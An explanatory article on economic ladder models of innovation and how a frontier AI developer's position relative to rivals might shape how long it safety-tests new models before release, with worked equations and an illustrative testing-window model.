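# Ladder models of innovation and safety testing before frontier AI releases

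## What is a ladder model of innovation, and what counts as cutting corners on testing?

A ladder model of innovation is an economic model in which products improve in discrete steps and each successful innovation moves a firm up one step. Economists use such models to work out how much firms spend on research and how that spending depends on whether a firm is ahead of, level with or behind its rival. The idea entered growth theory in the late 1980s. In 2025 Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared half of the Nobel economics prize for a model of this kind. The prize committee's plain-language background, *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), edited by Kerstin Enflo and John Hassler, describes firms that climb to the top of a ladder, earn a monopoly profit for a while, and lose it when another firm brings out a better product.

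Companies that build the most capable AI systems also compete in steps, one model release after another. Before a release, they have to find out whether the new model is dangerous, a task that the ladder models leave out. Testing takes time, which a rival can use to get ahead. The question is whether a developer's position on the ladder predicts how much it tests.

### Two firms on a ladder

Suppose two firms, A and B, make electric bicycles, and buyers care only about range and price. Each new generation of battery carries a rider 20 per cent further than the last. A's bicycle goes 72 kilometres on a charge and B's goes 60, so A is the leader, B is the follower, and the gap between them is one step. If both bicycles cost 1,000 euros to build, B cannot sell below that for long, and A can charge almost 1,200 euros while still offering more kilometres per euro. A therefore takes the whole market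 and makes nearly 200 euros on every bicycle.

If B also reaches 72 kilometres, the firms are tied, which economists often call "neck and neck". Each can win all the customers by cutting its price slightly, so profits fall to almost nothing unless the two manage to keep prices up together. Tied firms therefore have a strong reason to get ahead, and fiercer competition makes it stronger (the escape-competition effect). Fiercer competition can also discourage a follower from catching up, because tied firms then earn so little (the discouragement effect).

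Innovation in these models arrives at random. Spending can raise a firm's chance of having the next battery soon, but can't guarantee it. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the innovation arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. At a hazard rate of 0.1 a month, the average wait is ten months. In the usual version, the time a firm has already spent trying does not change the hazard rate, so a firm that has tried for ten months without success still faces an average wait of ten more.

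Spending raises the hazard rate, but each further increase costs more. In *What Do We Learn From Schumpeterian Growth Theory?* (Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt, 2013), doubling the rate takes four times as much research labour. If A's hazard rate is 0.1 and B's is 0.2, B has a two-in-three chance of making the next breakthrough. A follower can also copy, which the paper models as a fixed addition to its hazard rate that requires no spending.

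The models differ in how far a success moves the follower. With leapfrogging, B's next success takes it from 60 kilometres straight to 86, past A. In a step-by-step model, the same success takes B only to 72. B then needs another success to lead, and by then A is competing for it too.

### Where the models came from

The earliest models in this line had no ladder. Around 1980, economists including Glenn Loury, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz studied patent races, in which firms compete once for a single discovery and the first to make it wins the prize. In most of these models, a firm's chance of success depended only on its current spending. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues pointed out that such a contest is not really a race, because no firm can pull ahead.

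Fudenberg and colleagues instead let experience count, so that a firm's hazard rate rose with the time it had already spent on research. In a market that can support only one research programme, a firm that starts even slightly later and can never overtake in experience drops out at once, because both firms can see that it would eventually have to give up. Competition returned when they split the research into two stages. A firm that was behind could then finish the first stage first and become the favourite, so it had a reason to stay in.

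Two 1987 papers then examined how much effort each competitor makes during the race. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that both make more effort as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found a similar pattern in a two-stage race, where the leader does more research than the follower and both firms do more if the follower catches up.

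A model of a single race leaves out what happens after it ends. Grossman and Helpman (1989), in *Quality Ladders in the Theory of Growth*, observed that each new product stays at the frontier only until better ones replace it, as the phonograph replaced the gramophone and the compact disc player replaced the phonograph. In their model, every product has its own quality ladder, and entrepreneurs race on all the ladders at once. The working paper became a journal article in 1991.

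The leader in their model does no research. If each step doubles quality, an outsider who takes the lead gains a profit equal to half of what customers spend on the product. A leader who extends its lead from one step to two gains only another quarter of that spending. If research costs are the same for both, outsiders make every innovation, and each one leapfrogs an incumbent. The same is true of the model that Aghion and Howitt began in 1987 and published in 1992.

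That picture fits most industries poorly, since established firms do much of the innovating. In *Competition and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, Aghion, Harris and Vickers (1997) ruled out leapfrogging, so a follower had to catch up with the leader before it could compete for the lead. The usual justification is that a leader gains tacit knowledge, which a rival cannot duplicate without doing its own research.

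The 1997 model also capped the gap at one step. Aghion, Harris, Howitt and Vickers (2001) removed the cap in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, so a leader could get any distance ahead. The name "step by step" is slightly misleading, because in the 2000 working-paper version a follower closes any gap, however wide, with one success and needs a second only to take the lead.

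The distinction between the two families is also not sharp. According to a footnote in the same working paper, its main results would still hold if a successful follower moved slightly ahead of the leader instead of drawing exactly level. *Catching-up or Leapfrogging* goes further and lets a successful firm either catch up or leapfrog, and the probability of leapfrogging is one of the factors that affect innovation and growth in its model.

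### What happens between training and release

In all of these ladder models, a firm can sell an innovation as soon as it arrives. A frontier developer (a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of the day) normally tests a new model before selling it.

The developer's own staff do some of the testing. They measure whether the model has dangerous abilities, such as giving real help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They also do red-teaming, which means acting as attackers and trying to get the model to do what it is supposed to refuse. Because a refusal can hide an ability, testers may also use a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to decline harmful requests.

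The developer then builds and checks safeguards. These include refusal training and classifiers, which are separate filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Around the time of release, the developer publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

If the developer allows it, external evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. These are organisations outside the company, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the non-profit METR. How much they can learn depends on what the developer gives them, which *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides into access to the model, information about it, and time.

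An evaluator with "black-box" access can only send the model queries and read its outputs, which sometimes include its written-out reasoning. Evaluators can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on their prompting skill. "Grey-box" access also lets them see part of the model's internals and train it further on their own data, which can bring out behaviour that queries miss. "White-box" access exposes the whole model, which allows the most accurate tests but carries the largest risk that trade secrets leak.

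The information that companies give outside evaluators also varies widely. At the low end, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. At the high end, an evaluator would read the full internal test reports.

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators given three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems. Such evaluators rely on existing tools and public benchmarks, and lack the time to design new tests, build software suited to the model or rerun failed tests. Longer testing can also benefit developers, since it helps to catch false alarms as well as missed dangers. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations, while outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

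If the hazard rate for the arrival of a rival's next model is 0.1 a month, there is roughly a 9 per cent chance that the model arrives during those 20 days of testing.

### Five forms of cutting corners

Cutting corners means releasing a model with less testing than the developer would choose, or has promised, if no rival were pressing. It can take five forms that outsiders have some hope of observing:

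1. A shorter testing window. The window is the time between testers' first access to a near-final model and its release.
2. Shallower tests. The dates stay the same, but evaluators get less access or information, or the developer runs old tests that a new model has outgrown. A developer might also report results only with the safeguards switched on, which makes a model look safer than it will be once someone gets around them.
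3. Testing an earlier version than the one released. The results may be sound, but they describe a different model.
4. A late or missing report. The tests may have been excellent. Customers, governments and other researchers still have to do without the results while people are already using the model.
5. A lowered safety requirement. The developer changes its own rule about which results or safeguards a release needs, so that a model passes that would have failed before. Every test can go ahead in full and on time.

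The first and fourth are the easiest to check because they depend on dates. An outsider can detect a lowered requirement by comparing the old text with the new one, if the developer publishes both. Shallow tests are much harder to spot because most of the people who know how thorough the testing was work at the company or are bound by confidentiality agreements.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the version evaluators received is too different from the one released. A developer can avoid this by giving evaluators access when the model is nearly finished, but that means a shorter evaluation or a later release.

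This is one reason why a short window alone proves little. Another is that the release may be a small update to a model that evaluators already know well, in which case Charnock and colleagues suggest that light access might be enough. Calendar days are also a poor measure of work. Their argument for longer windows assumes a fixed number of testers, but a larger team, or one with its tests already built, can do more in a week than a small team starting from scratch. The length of the window for outsiders also doesn't show how long the developer's own staff had been testing.

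A short testing window does not show that the tests were shallow, that they covered the wrong version, that the report was late or that anyone lowered a requirement. It also does not show the first form on the list, a window *shorter* than the developer would otherwise have allowed. Showing that requires a comparison, but nobody can observe the same release without the rival. The window can instead be compared with a written promise, such as a fixed number of days, or with the developer's own record from times when its rivals were further away.

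The definition therefore excludes some bad testing. A developer that always gives evaluators one week, whether its nearest rival is level or a year behind, may be careless, but it is not cutting corners in this sense unless it promised more. Evidence for the ladder model would be the same developer changing how much it tests as it moves between leading, following and being tied.

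## Who has most to gain from the next step: the leader, the follower or tied firms?

A firm's position on the ladder should affect its behaviour only if the value of the next step depends on that position. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) calculates this value for two firms that are never more than one step apart. In its model, tied firms gain most from the next step, the follower gains less and the leader gains nothing. The result for the leader depends on an assumption that other models drop, and the follower's incentive changes considerably if it can leapfrog the leader.

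### The one-step model

The leader's yearly profit, π₁, depends on the size of a step. If each step is a 20 per cent improvement, as with the bicycle batteries, π₁ is a sixth of what customers spend. The follower's profit, π₋₁, is zero because the leader takes the whole market.

Each tied firm earns π₀, which is zero in an all-out price war and half of π₁ if the two firms keep prices as high as a leader would and split the profit. Aghion and colleagues use π₀ to measure competition, which is fiercer when π₀ is lower. The number of firms is always two, so fiercer competition doesn't mean more rivals.

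A firm chooses its research effort, n, which is its hazard rate for moving up one step. An effort of n costs n²/2 a year. Copying adds h to a follower's hazard rate at no cost. A tied firm's effort is n₀ and a follower's is n₋₁.

V₁, V₀ and V₋₁ are the values of leading, being tied and following. Each is everything that a firm in that position can expect to earn from now on, less its research costs, with later money discounted at a rate r. Three equations link them:

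rV₁ = π₁ + (n₋₁ + h)(V₀ − V₁)

rV₀ = π₀ + n₀(V₁ − V₀) + n₀′(V₋₁ − V₀) − n₀²/2

rV₋₁ = π₋₁ + (n₋₁ + h)(V₀ − V₋₁) − n₋₁²/2

The left side of each line is the yearly return on holding the position, just as a bond worth 100 at 3 per cent returns 3 a year. On the right side, the leader collects its profit but may drop into a tie, at the hazard rate n₋₁ + h. A tied firm collects π₀ and pays for its research, and it may move ahead through its own effort or fall behind through its rival's effort, n₀′. The follower also pays for research but can only move up.

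Each firm picks the effort that gives it the highest value. A small increase in effort costs n for each unit added to the hazard rate, because n is the slope of n²/2. The benefit of each added unit is the gain from moving up. A firm therefore raises its effort until the two are equal:

n₀ = V₁ − V₀

n₋₁ = V₀ − V₋₁

So a firm's effort in this model is exactly what it has to gain from the next step.

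The two tied firms choose the same effort, so n₀′ equals n₀. Substituting the effort rules into the first two value equations gives:

rV₁ = π₁ − n₀n₋₁ − hn₀

rV₀ = π₀ + n₀²/2 − n₀n₋₁

The term n₀n₋₁ is in both lines, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. For a discount rate close to zero, this leaves n₀²/2 + hn₀ = π₁ − π₀. Subtracting the follower's equation from the tied firm's in the same way gives n₋₁²/2 + (h + n₀)n₋₁ = π₀ + n₀²/2. Both are quadratic equations, with these solutions:

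n₀ = −h + √(h² + 2(π₁ − π₀))

n₋₁ = −(h + n₀) + √(h² + n₀² + 2π₁)

As the discount rate r approaches zero, the three values grow without limit, but the differences between them stay finite, and effort depends only on those differences. A higher discount rate has the same effect on tied firms as easier imitation, since r + h replaces h in the first formula. A firm values a lead less when a rival will soon copy it or when the firm discounts later profits more heavily.

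### Escape and discouragement

Suppose a leader earns 1 a year and the imitation rate is 0.1. If tied firms manage to keep prices fairly high, with π₀ = 0.4, the formulas give:

n₀ = −0.1 + √1.21 = 1.00

n₋₁ = −1.1 + √3.01 ≈ 0.63

A tied firm therefore stands to gain about one and a half times as much from its next step as a follower does. It spends 0.5 a year on research but earns only 0.4, so it runs at a loss in the hope of becoming the leader. Ties last six months on average, because a success by either firm ends them. A lead lasts about 16 months.

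In a price war, tied firms earn nothing (π₀ = 0). Moving ahead then adds 1 to a firm's profit instead of 0.6, so tied firms' effort rises to 1.32. This is the escape-competition effect. The follower's effort falls to 0.52 because of the discouragement effect.

The follower tries to draw level, even though tied firms earn zero profit, because drawing level gives it the chance to take the lead. The right-hand side of the follower's quadratic equation is π₀ + n₀²/2, where the second term is the value per year of that chance, net of research costs. The price war cuts the profit from tying, π₀, from 0.4 to zero but raises the value of the chance from 0.50 to 0.87, so the two changes almost cancel.

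The follower is discouraged mostly because the old leader will try harder to pull ahead once the firms are level, which makes the follower more likely to end up behind again. If the old leader tried no harder than before, the follower's effort would fall only from 0.63 to 0.62. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, call the attraction of a future lead the "anticipated escape-competition effect" and note that it partly offsets the discouragement of followers.

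Tied firms make more effort than followers at every level of competition in this model. Each tied firm earns at most half of a leader's profit, so moving from a tie into the lead adds at least as much profit as moving from behind into a tie.

It is less certain whether competition raises or lowers the follower's research effort. In the 2001 model by Aghion and colleagues, competition means how readily customers switch between the two firms' products. If they never switch, every firm earns the same whatever its technology, and no firm has a reason to do research. A little competition therefore encourages followers as well as tied firms. More competition discourages followers only when competition is already strong, and even perfect competition does not reduce their effort to zero.

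### Why innovation can rise and then fall

Fiercer competition raises effort when firms are tied and lowers it when one leads, so its effect on total innovation depends on how much of the time firms are tied. That share depends in turn on their efforts. Two tied firms break the tie at a combined rate of 2n₀, and a follower catches up at the rate n₋₁ + h. Over a long period, ties must form as often as they end, so the share of time spent tied is (n₋₁ + h) / (2n₀ + n₋₁ + h).

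The table gives the results for a leader's profit of 1 and two rates of imitation. The last column counts every upward step by either firm. Half of these steps bring a follower level with the leader and don't improve the best product on the market.

| Imitation rate (h) | Tied profit (π₀) | Tied firm's effort | Follower's effort | Share of time tied | Steps per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 30% | 1.09 |
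| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 27% | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.32 | 0.52 | 19% | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 41% | 1.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 33% | 1.13 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.07 | 0.35 | 26% | 1.11 |

With an imitation rate of 0.4, innovation rises as competition increases and then falls again. Aghion and colleagues found this inverted U in British patent data and developed the model to explain it. When competition is weak, tied firms have little reason to pull ahead, so ties are common and extra competition mostly makes tied firms try harder. When competition is strong, one tied firm soon pulls ahead and the other is slow to catch up. Most industries then have a leader and a follower, and extra competition mostly discourages the follower.

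Innovation peaks when firms spend exactly a third of their time tied, where a follower catches up at the same rate as each tied firm breaks away. With an imitation rate of 0.1, firms are tied only 30 per cent of the time even when they share the full profit. They therefore start beyond the peak, and more competition only reduces innovation.

If the leader's profit is 1, innovation follows an inverted U as competition increases only when the imitation rate is between about 0.2 and 0.66. Above that range, innovation always rises with competition. Within the range, easier imitation moves the peak towards fiercer competition, meaning a lower profit for tied firms. Innovation peaks at a tied profit of almost 0.5 when the imitation rate is 0.2, at 0.3 when it is 0.4, and at 0.07 when it is 0.6.

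When Aghion and colleagues let the gap between leader and follower grow to any size, growth usually kept rising with competition, so the falling half of the curve is not a general result. The exceptions required steps far too large to fit the actual figures for growth and research spending.

Firms' efforts can also change without changing the total number of innovations. In the table, an imitation rate of 0.4 gives 1.11 steps a year both when tied firms share the full profit and when they are in a price war. But in the price war, a tied firm makes over 50% more effort and a follower makes about a third less.

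### When the leader keeps working

A leader in the one-step model has no reason to innovate. If it moves up a step, the follower immediately learns the technology the leader just left behind, so the gap is still one step and the leader's profit is unchanged.

David Encaoua and David Ulph make the same assumption in *Catching-up or Leapfrogging* (2000) and suggest why it might hold. Getting a second step ahead may be too expensive, imitation may become easy once the leader is more than one step ahead, or patents may protect only the latest technology. If none of these applies, the leader can extend its lead, and whether it does depends on what it would gain.

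Another step may bring the leader more profit. In the 2001 model by Aghion and colleagues, a leader that is n steps ahead puts in effort proportional to Vₙ₊₁ − Vₙ, the gain from one more step. This gain depends heavily on the size of the steps. If each step doubles quality, as in Grossman and Helpman's example, the second step adds only half as much profit as the first. If each step improves quality by 20 per cent, the first earns the leader 17 per cent of customers' spending as profit and the second adds 14 per cent, so the leader has nearly as much reason to continue as it had to get ahead.

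If steps are enormous, a single step gives the leader almost all the available profit, so it stops doing research, while if steps are tiny, it does about as much research as a tied firm. Aghion and colleagues also solved the model by computer for a step of 13.5 per cent. They chose this step size and a research cost that together roughly match postwar American growth and research spending. With these values, leaders did research, but less than tied firms.

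Extra distance may also make the lead more secure, though not directly in the basic version of this model, where a follower closes any gap with one success. Oddly, this assumption means that a firm five steps behind gains more from a success than a firm one step behind. If steps are small and customers see some difference between the two products, the firm five steps behind makes about five times as much effort.

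In one variant of the model, each extra step of lead cuts the follower's chance of catching up by a fixed proportion. Followers then do less research than in the basic version, while leaders do more because another step now protects the profit they already have. Tied firms also do more, for the same reason. The leader's response to a threat therefore depends on whether its own research can reduce that threat. More research gives the leader little protection if a follower can copy everything overnight.

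A leader can also protect itself by keeping an innovation off the market, so that the follower cannot learn from the product. In a further variant of the model, leaders sometimes do this, but never when their latest innovation puts them only one step ahead.

In the single races modelled by Harris and Vickers and by Grossman and Shapiro, the leader still has to reach the finish, and it works harder than the follower. One reason may be that the leader has more to lose from a tie than the follower has to gain. If a leader earns 1 a year, a follower earns nothing and tied firms earn 0.4 each, the leader loses 0.6 a year from a tie and the follower gains only 0.4, because their combined profit falls from 1 to 0.8.

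Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, found that the gap between two firms tends to move in whichever direction raises their joint payoff. If the firms earn more jointly when one has a clear lead, that tends to widen the gap. But the joint payoff also includes both firms' research costs, which can push the gap the other way. In some equilibria the follower works harder than the leader, even though every other influence favours the leader, because the pattern of research costs and the movement of the gap reinforce each other.

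*A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) models two firms that compete without end and finds that, unlike in some other models, competition is not generally fiercest when they are closest. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead to put its rival out of reach, and also when it is behind, both to regain the lead and to stop the rival from getting out of reach.

People in laboratory races behave more like the firms in the older models. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008), in *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, found that investment was highest when rivals were close, and Kassab and Xie (2025) found that tied players made the most effort, leaders less and followers the least. The theory gives good reasons to expect tied firms to make a large effort, but it does not settle how a leader's effort compares with its follower's.

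### When a follower can jump ahead

A follower that can leapfrog the leader doesn't have to compete from a level position first. In the patent races modelled by Fudenberg and colleagues, the chance to overtake can also keep a follower in a race it would otherwise quit because the leader had a tiny head start. A good chance of winning won't keep the follower in the race if it has no hope of becoming the favourite.

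In one of these models, a firm can overtake its rival because each learns about the other's research one period late. In each period, a firm can stand still, advance one step, or advance two steps at more than twice the cost of one. The first firm to cover a fixed distance wins a patent. If both cover it in the same period, the patent goes to the firm that has gone further, and if they have gone equally far, each has an even chance of winning it.

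Near the end of the race, tied firms both sprint. A firm two or more steps behind gives up, and the leader slows to the cheap pace. At a gap of one step, both firms have to be unpredictable. Suppose the patent is worth 20, one step costs 1 and a sprint costs 3, while the leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the follower knew the leader would take the cheap step, it would sprint and get an even chance of the patent. If it knew the leader would sprint, it would give up, and the leader would have spent 2 more than it needed to.

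Both firms therefore choose at random in equilibrium. With these figures, the leader sprints 70 per cent of the time, while the follower sprints 20 per cent of the time and otherwise gives up.

A follower can hope to catch up only because the leader learns about its progress after a delay. As that delay shrinks towards zero, a follower gives up even when it is only one step behind, and firms compete only when they are tied. Secrecy can therefore make a race last longer than it would if firms had full information about each other.

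*Catching-up or Leapfrogging* returns to the endless ladder and leaves it to chance how far a success carries the follower. With probability θ it overtakes the leader, and otherwise it draws level. The follower's effort is then proportional to:

(V₀ − V₋₁) + θ(V₁ − V₀)

The first part is the gain from drawing level. The second is the further gain from taking the lead, weighted by the chance that a success brings the lead. If θ is zero, the formula is the same as in the step-by-step model.

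In Encaoua and Ulph's main numerical example, competition is fierce and a tied firm earns hardly more than a follower. As θ rises from 0 to 1, the follower's effort increases from 0.74 to 1.02, and a tied firm's effort falls from 1.73 to 0.99. Tied firms make less effort because a lead is worth less when the rival can take it in a single move. The follower makes more effort than a tied firm only when θ is above 0.9, so a small chance of leapfrogging would not change the ranking.

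Leapfrogging can also remove the effect of competition on followers. If every success takes the follower into the lead, firms never tie, so the profit they would earn when tied doesn't matter. With a leader's profit of 1, a follower's profit of zero and no imitation, the follower's effort is 0.82 whether a tied firm would earn 0.4 or nothing. In the step-by-step model with the same profits, cutting a tied firm's profit from 0.4 to zero would lower the follower's effort from 0.69 to 0.59.

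When competition is fiercer, customers switch more readily to the better product, so the leader earns more and the follower less. This gives the follower more reason to leapfrog, but in the simulations it raised the follower's effort only when θ was high. The discouragement effect is therefore strongest where a follower has to draw level with the leader before overtaking it.

In Aghion and Howitt's 1992 model, outsiders make every innovation because of Kenneth Arrow's replacement effect. An outsider gains more from a better product than the current monopolist would, because the monopolist's new profit would partly replace one it already earns.

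Aghion and colleagues point out, however, that the incumbent will do no research at all only if it is also no better at research than the outsiders and doubling the research budget doubles the chance of success. If each further increase in effort costs more than the last, as with a cost of n²/2, the first small effort costs almost nothing, so an incumbent with anything to gain from another step will do at least some research.

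A firm can choose how risky its research is as well as how much to do. In *Two Ways to the Top*, firms have a standard method and a "crazy" one, and a single success with either takes the follower past the leader. With only the standard method, both firms try hardest when the gap is small. When both methods are available, the follower switches to the crazy one once the gap is large enough.

When the crazy method is cheaper, the follower puts in more effort if it is far behind and less if it is close. A firm that is slightly behind has less to lose from falling further back if it could then afford the crazy method. Leaders also have less to gain from moving far ahead.

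Liu (2023) found a similar pattern in a contest where the follower gives up once the leader is far enough ahead. Before giving up, the follower tries a risky move, which Liu calls a "Hail Mary", however poor its return. If the return is neither high nor low, the leader also makes this move when the follower is close to dropping out, to pre-empt the follower.

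## What does the model predict once each step must be tested before release?

Economic models of research usually treat safety testing as a fixed cost or a temporary delay, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). If every firm had to test for the same four weeks, a firm's position on the ladder could not affect how long it tested. To show which firms would cut testing short, a model has to let each firm decide when to stop.

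The extension below adds the testing requirement to the model in the simplest way. It is an illustration, not a published model, and its numbers don't describe any real company.

### A firm that chooses when to stop

Suppose a firm has just finished a product that will take it up one step, and tests it for T weeks before releasing it. If releasing the product untested would cost the firm L on average, in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, the expected loss after T weeks of testing is L·e^(−kT). The rate k measures how fast testing reduces this loss. At k = 0.5, each week of testing removes about 39 per cent of the remaining loss.

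Each week of delay also costs the firm δG, where G is the value of the step to the firm and δ combines the firm's impatience with the chance that a rival moves first. G is the same gain that determined the firm's research effort in the one-step model. If a tied firm's rival releases first, the firm's own product will only bring it level instead of putting it in the lead. The difference in value between those two positions is V₁ − V₀, which equals G.

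The firm picks the T that makes L·e^(−kT) + δGT as small as possible. A little more testing reduces the expected loss at the rate kL·e^(−kT) and adds delay costs at the rate δG. The firm stops when the two are equal:

T* = (1/k) · ln(kL / (δG))

If kL is less than δG, the firm doesn't test at all, because even the first day would cost more than it saved.

Software engineers have had a rule like this since about 1980. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) describes the original version by Goel and Okumoto, which weighs the extra cost of fixing a fault after release against the cost of further testing and late delivery. The ladder model adds a reason why delay hurts some firms more than others.

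Because of the logarithm, doubling L always adds the same amount of testing, 1.4 weeks at k = 0.5, and doubling G or δ removes the same amount. The expected loss remaining at release is δG/k, which doesn't depend on L. A firm therefore tests a more dangerous product for longer, but releases it with the same expected loss as a safer one.

### How long each firm tests

Let k = 0.5 and kL/δ = 5. These values fit a firm that worries only about a rival with a hazard rate of 0.1 a month and would lose an average of about 12 weeks of a leader's profit by releasing an untested product.

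The gains come from the one-step model with a leader's profit of 1 and an imitation rate of 0.1. A follower that leapfrogs catches up and takes the lead in one move, so it gains V₁ − V₋₁, the sum of the other two gains. This assumes that the chance to leapfrog does not change the three values.

| Tied profit (π₀) | Position | Gain from the step (G) | Weeks of testing | Expected loss left at release |
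|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Tied firm | 1.00 | 3.2 | 20% |
| 0.4 | Follower that can only draw level | 0.63 | 4.1 | 13% |
| 0.4 | Follower that can leapfrog | 1.63 | 2.2 | 33% |
| 0 | Tied firm | 1.32 | 2.7 | 26% |
| 0 | Follower that can only draw level | 0.52 | 4.5 | 10% |
| 0 | Follower that can leapfrog | 1.84 | 2.0 | 37% |

A follower whose next release can only bring it level with the leader tests for almost a week longer than a firm tied with its rival, because it has less to gain from the release. A price war widens this difference by making tied firms test less and followers test more. In general, whatever makes a firm work harder on its next product also makes it test that product for less time.

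The number of weeks means little, since L and δ are guesses. The difference between two positions is more reliable. A follower tests for 0.9 weeks longer than a tied firm whatever L and δ are, provided that both firms have the same values and do some testing. If testing worked five times more slowly, the difference would be 4.5 weeks.

The leader in the one-step model gains nothing from another step, so G is zero and the formula gives no finite answer. A real leader would eventually stop testing because testers cost money, but it has no reason to hurry. It can keep the finished product in reserve, go on testing, and release it if the follower catches up. With a tied profit of 0.4, the follower takes about 16 months on average to do so. A leader that would profit from a second step has some reason to release sooner.

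Only testing lost to pressure from a rival counts as cutting corners. If the threat from a rival makes up half of δ, the firm loses 1.4 weeks of testing to that pressure, because removing the threat would lengthen its window by that much. A short window can also result from better tests. If k doubled to 1, a tied firm would test for 2.3 weeks instead of 3.2, yet the expected loss left at release would fall from 20 per cent to 10 per cent.

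### Five predictions

1. Testing windows shrink as the gap closes. When a follower draws level, its next window falls from 4.1 weeks to 3.2, and the former leader starts to hurry as well.
2. A leader with a wide lead tests longest.
3. Followers test longer than tied firms if their next release can only bring them level. If it would put them in the lead, they test least of all.
4. Windows shrink when a rival's release is imminent. If the whole of δ comes from the rival, doubling the rival's hazard rate cuts a tied firm's window from 3.2 weeks to 1.8.
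5. Liability and the risk to a developer's reputation lengthen windows. Harm to other people does not, unless the developer pays for it.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe described a similar pattern in a later discussion of his essay *AI governance* (2020). He suggested thinking of competitive pressure as the amount by which extra investment raises a competitor's chance of winning. Pressure is weak when a competitor is so far ahead or behind that effort makes no difference, and it can be strong when the competitors are nearly level.

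This agrees with the first two predictions and adds that a firm far behind should not rush its testing either. The added prediction depends on how far one success can move the firm forward. In the uncapped step-by-step model, a firm five steps behind can gain about five times as much from a success as a firm one step behind, so it would test for about three weeks less.

*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) gives some support to the second prediction. It models competition between researchers who make breakthroughs in private and decide how long to develop them before publishing. When the researchers differ in ability, the one who makes discoveries faster also develops them for longer. One likely reason is that their slower rival is less likely to publish first.

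The fourth prediction changes if a firm knows exactly when its rival will release. If the date is a week away, a tied firm loses almost nothing by waiting until the day before, but it loses G if it misses the date. Once the date has passed, it can no longer be first, so it has much less reason to hurry. The firm therefore either releases just ahead of its rival or gives up on being first and tests properly.

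With the numbers above, the firm releases, because the expected loss after a week of testing is 0.14 and being first is worth 1. If L were ten times larger, the expected loss would be 1.4 and the firm would wait. Releases should therefore cluster just before known release dates, and most should be of products whose faults would do their makers little harm.

### Whose losses count

L includes only the developer's own loss. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace, and many of the possible harms from AI fall on third parties. If the total harm from a bad release were ten times the developer's own loss, someone who counted all of it and gave delay the same weight would have a tied firm test for 7.8 weeks instead of 3.2.

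The law can make a developer bear more of the harm. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and penalises those that fail to, but *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that these rules create no new liability for the harm that AI causes. The incentive therefore comes from penalties and publicity. In the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), firms' spending on checking falls towards the minimum feasible level as their exposure to liability approaches zero.

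Liability also has an upper limit. A company is "judgment-proof" if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully, a problem that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses for frontier AI. A developer worth 100 billion euros can lose at most 100 billion, whether a disaster does 200 billion euros of damage or 2 trillion. A disaster that would also end the developer's own profits does count towards L, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) builds a model of a race around that risk.

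More testing can leave the public worse off, because customers lose when a useful product arrives late. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) cites a 2006 model by Arora and colleagues in which a software monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The example gives every firm the same δ, although their rivals are not equally threatening. In the one-step model with a tied profit of 0.4, a tied firm's rival has a hazard rate of 1.00 a year, or about 2 per cent a week. A follower's rival is a leader that does no research, so the follower loses only through impatience. If each firm loses 1 per cent of G a week through impatience, the follower tests for about three weeks longer than a tied firm, instead of 0.9 weeks longer.

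The order could also reverse. In Harris and Vickers's models of a single race, the leader works hardest, so a follower may face more threat than a tied firm. The follower would then test for less time than the tied firm if its δ were more than about 1.6 times the tied firm's.

The assumption that L is unrelated to G matters even more. The closest published model, in *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), doesn't assume this. Two scientists work on the same project without seeing each other's progress, and each decides how long to let the work mature. More time produces better work, but whoever publishes first gets more of the credit. The scientists take less time when a rival is more likely to be working on the project, when the two probably started close together, or when coming first earns a much larger share of the credit.

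A project's value has no direct effect on how long competitors spend on it. A more valuable project raises the reward for careful work and the loss from coming second in the same proportion, so the two cancel out. In the model, more valuable projects are still more rushed, but only because they attract more competition.

The same thing would happen on the ladder if a bad release always cost a firm a fixed share of the step's value. G would drop out of the formula, and firms would differ only in δ. The third prediction therefore holds only if losses stay large even when the firm has little to gain from the release, as with fines, lawsuits or damage to sales of its other products.

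The figure of 2.2 weeks for a leapfrogging follower assumes that leapfrogging is rare. If it is common, a lead is worth less. Efforts in Encaoua and Ulph's main example are proportional to the gains from success, so they show how the windows would differ at k = 0.5. When nobody can leapfrog, a follower tests for 1.7 weeks longer than a tied firm. When every success is a leapfrog, a follower tests for less than half a day less than a tied firm. A follower should therefore be most tempted to rush when it has an unusual chance to take the lead.

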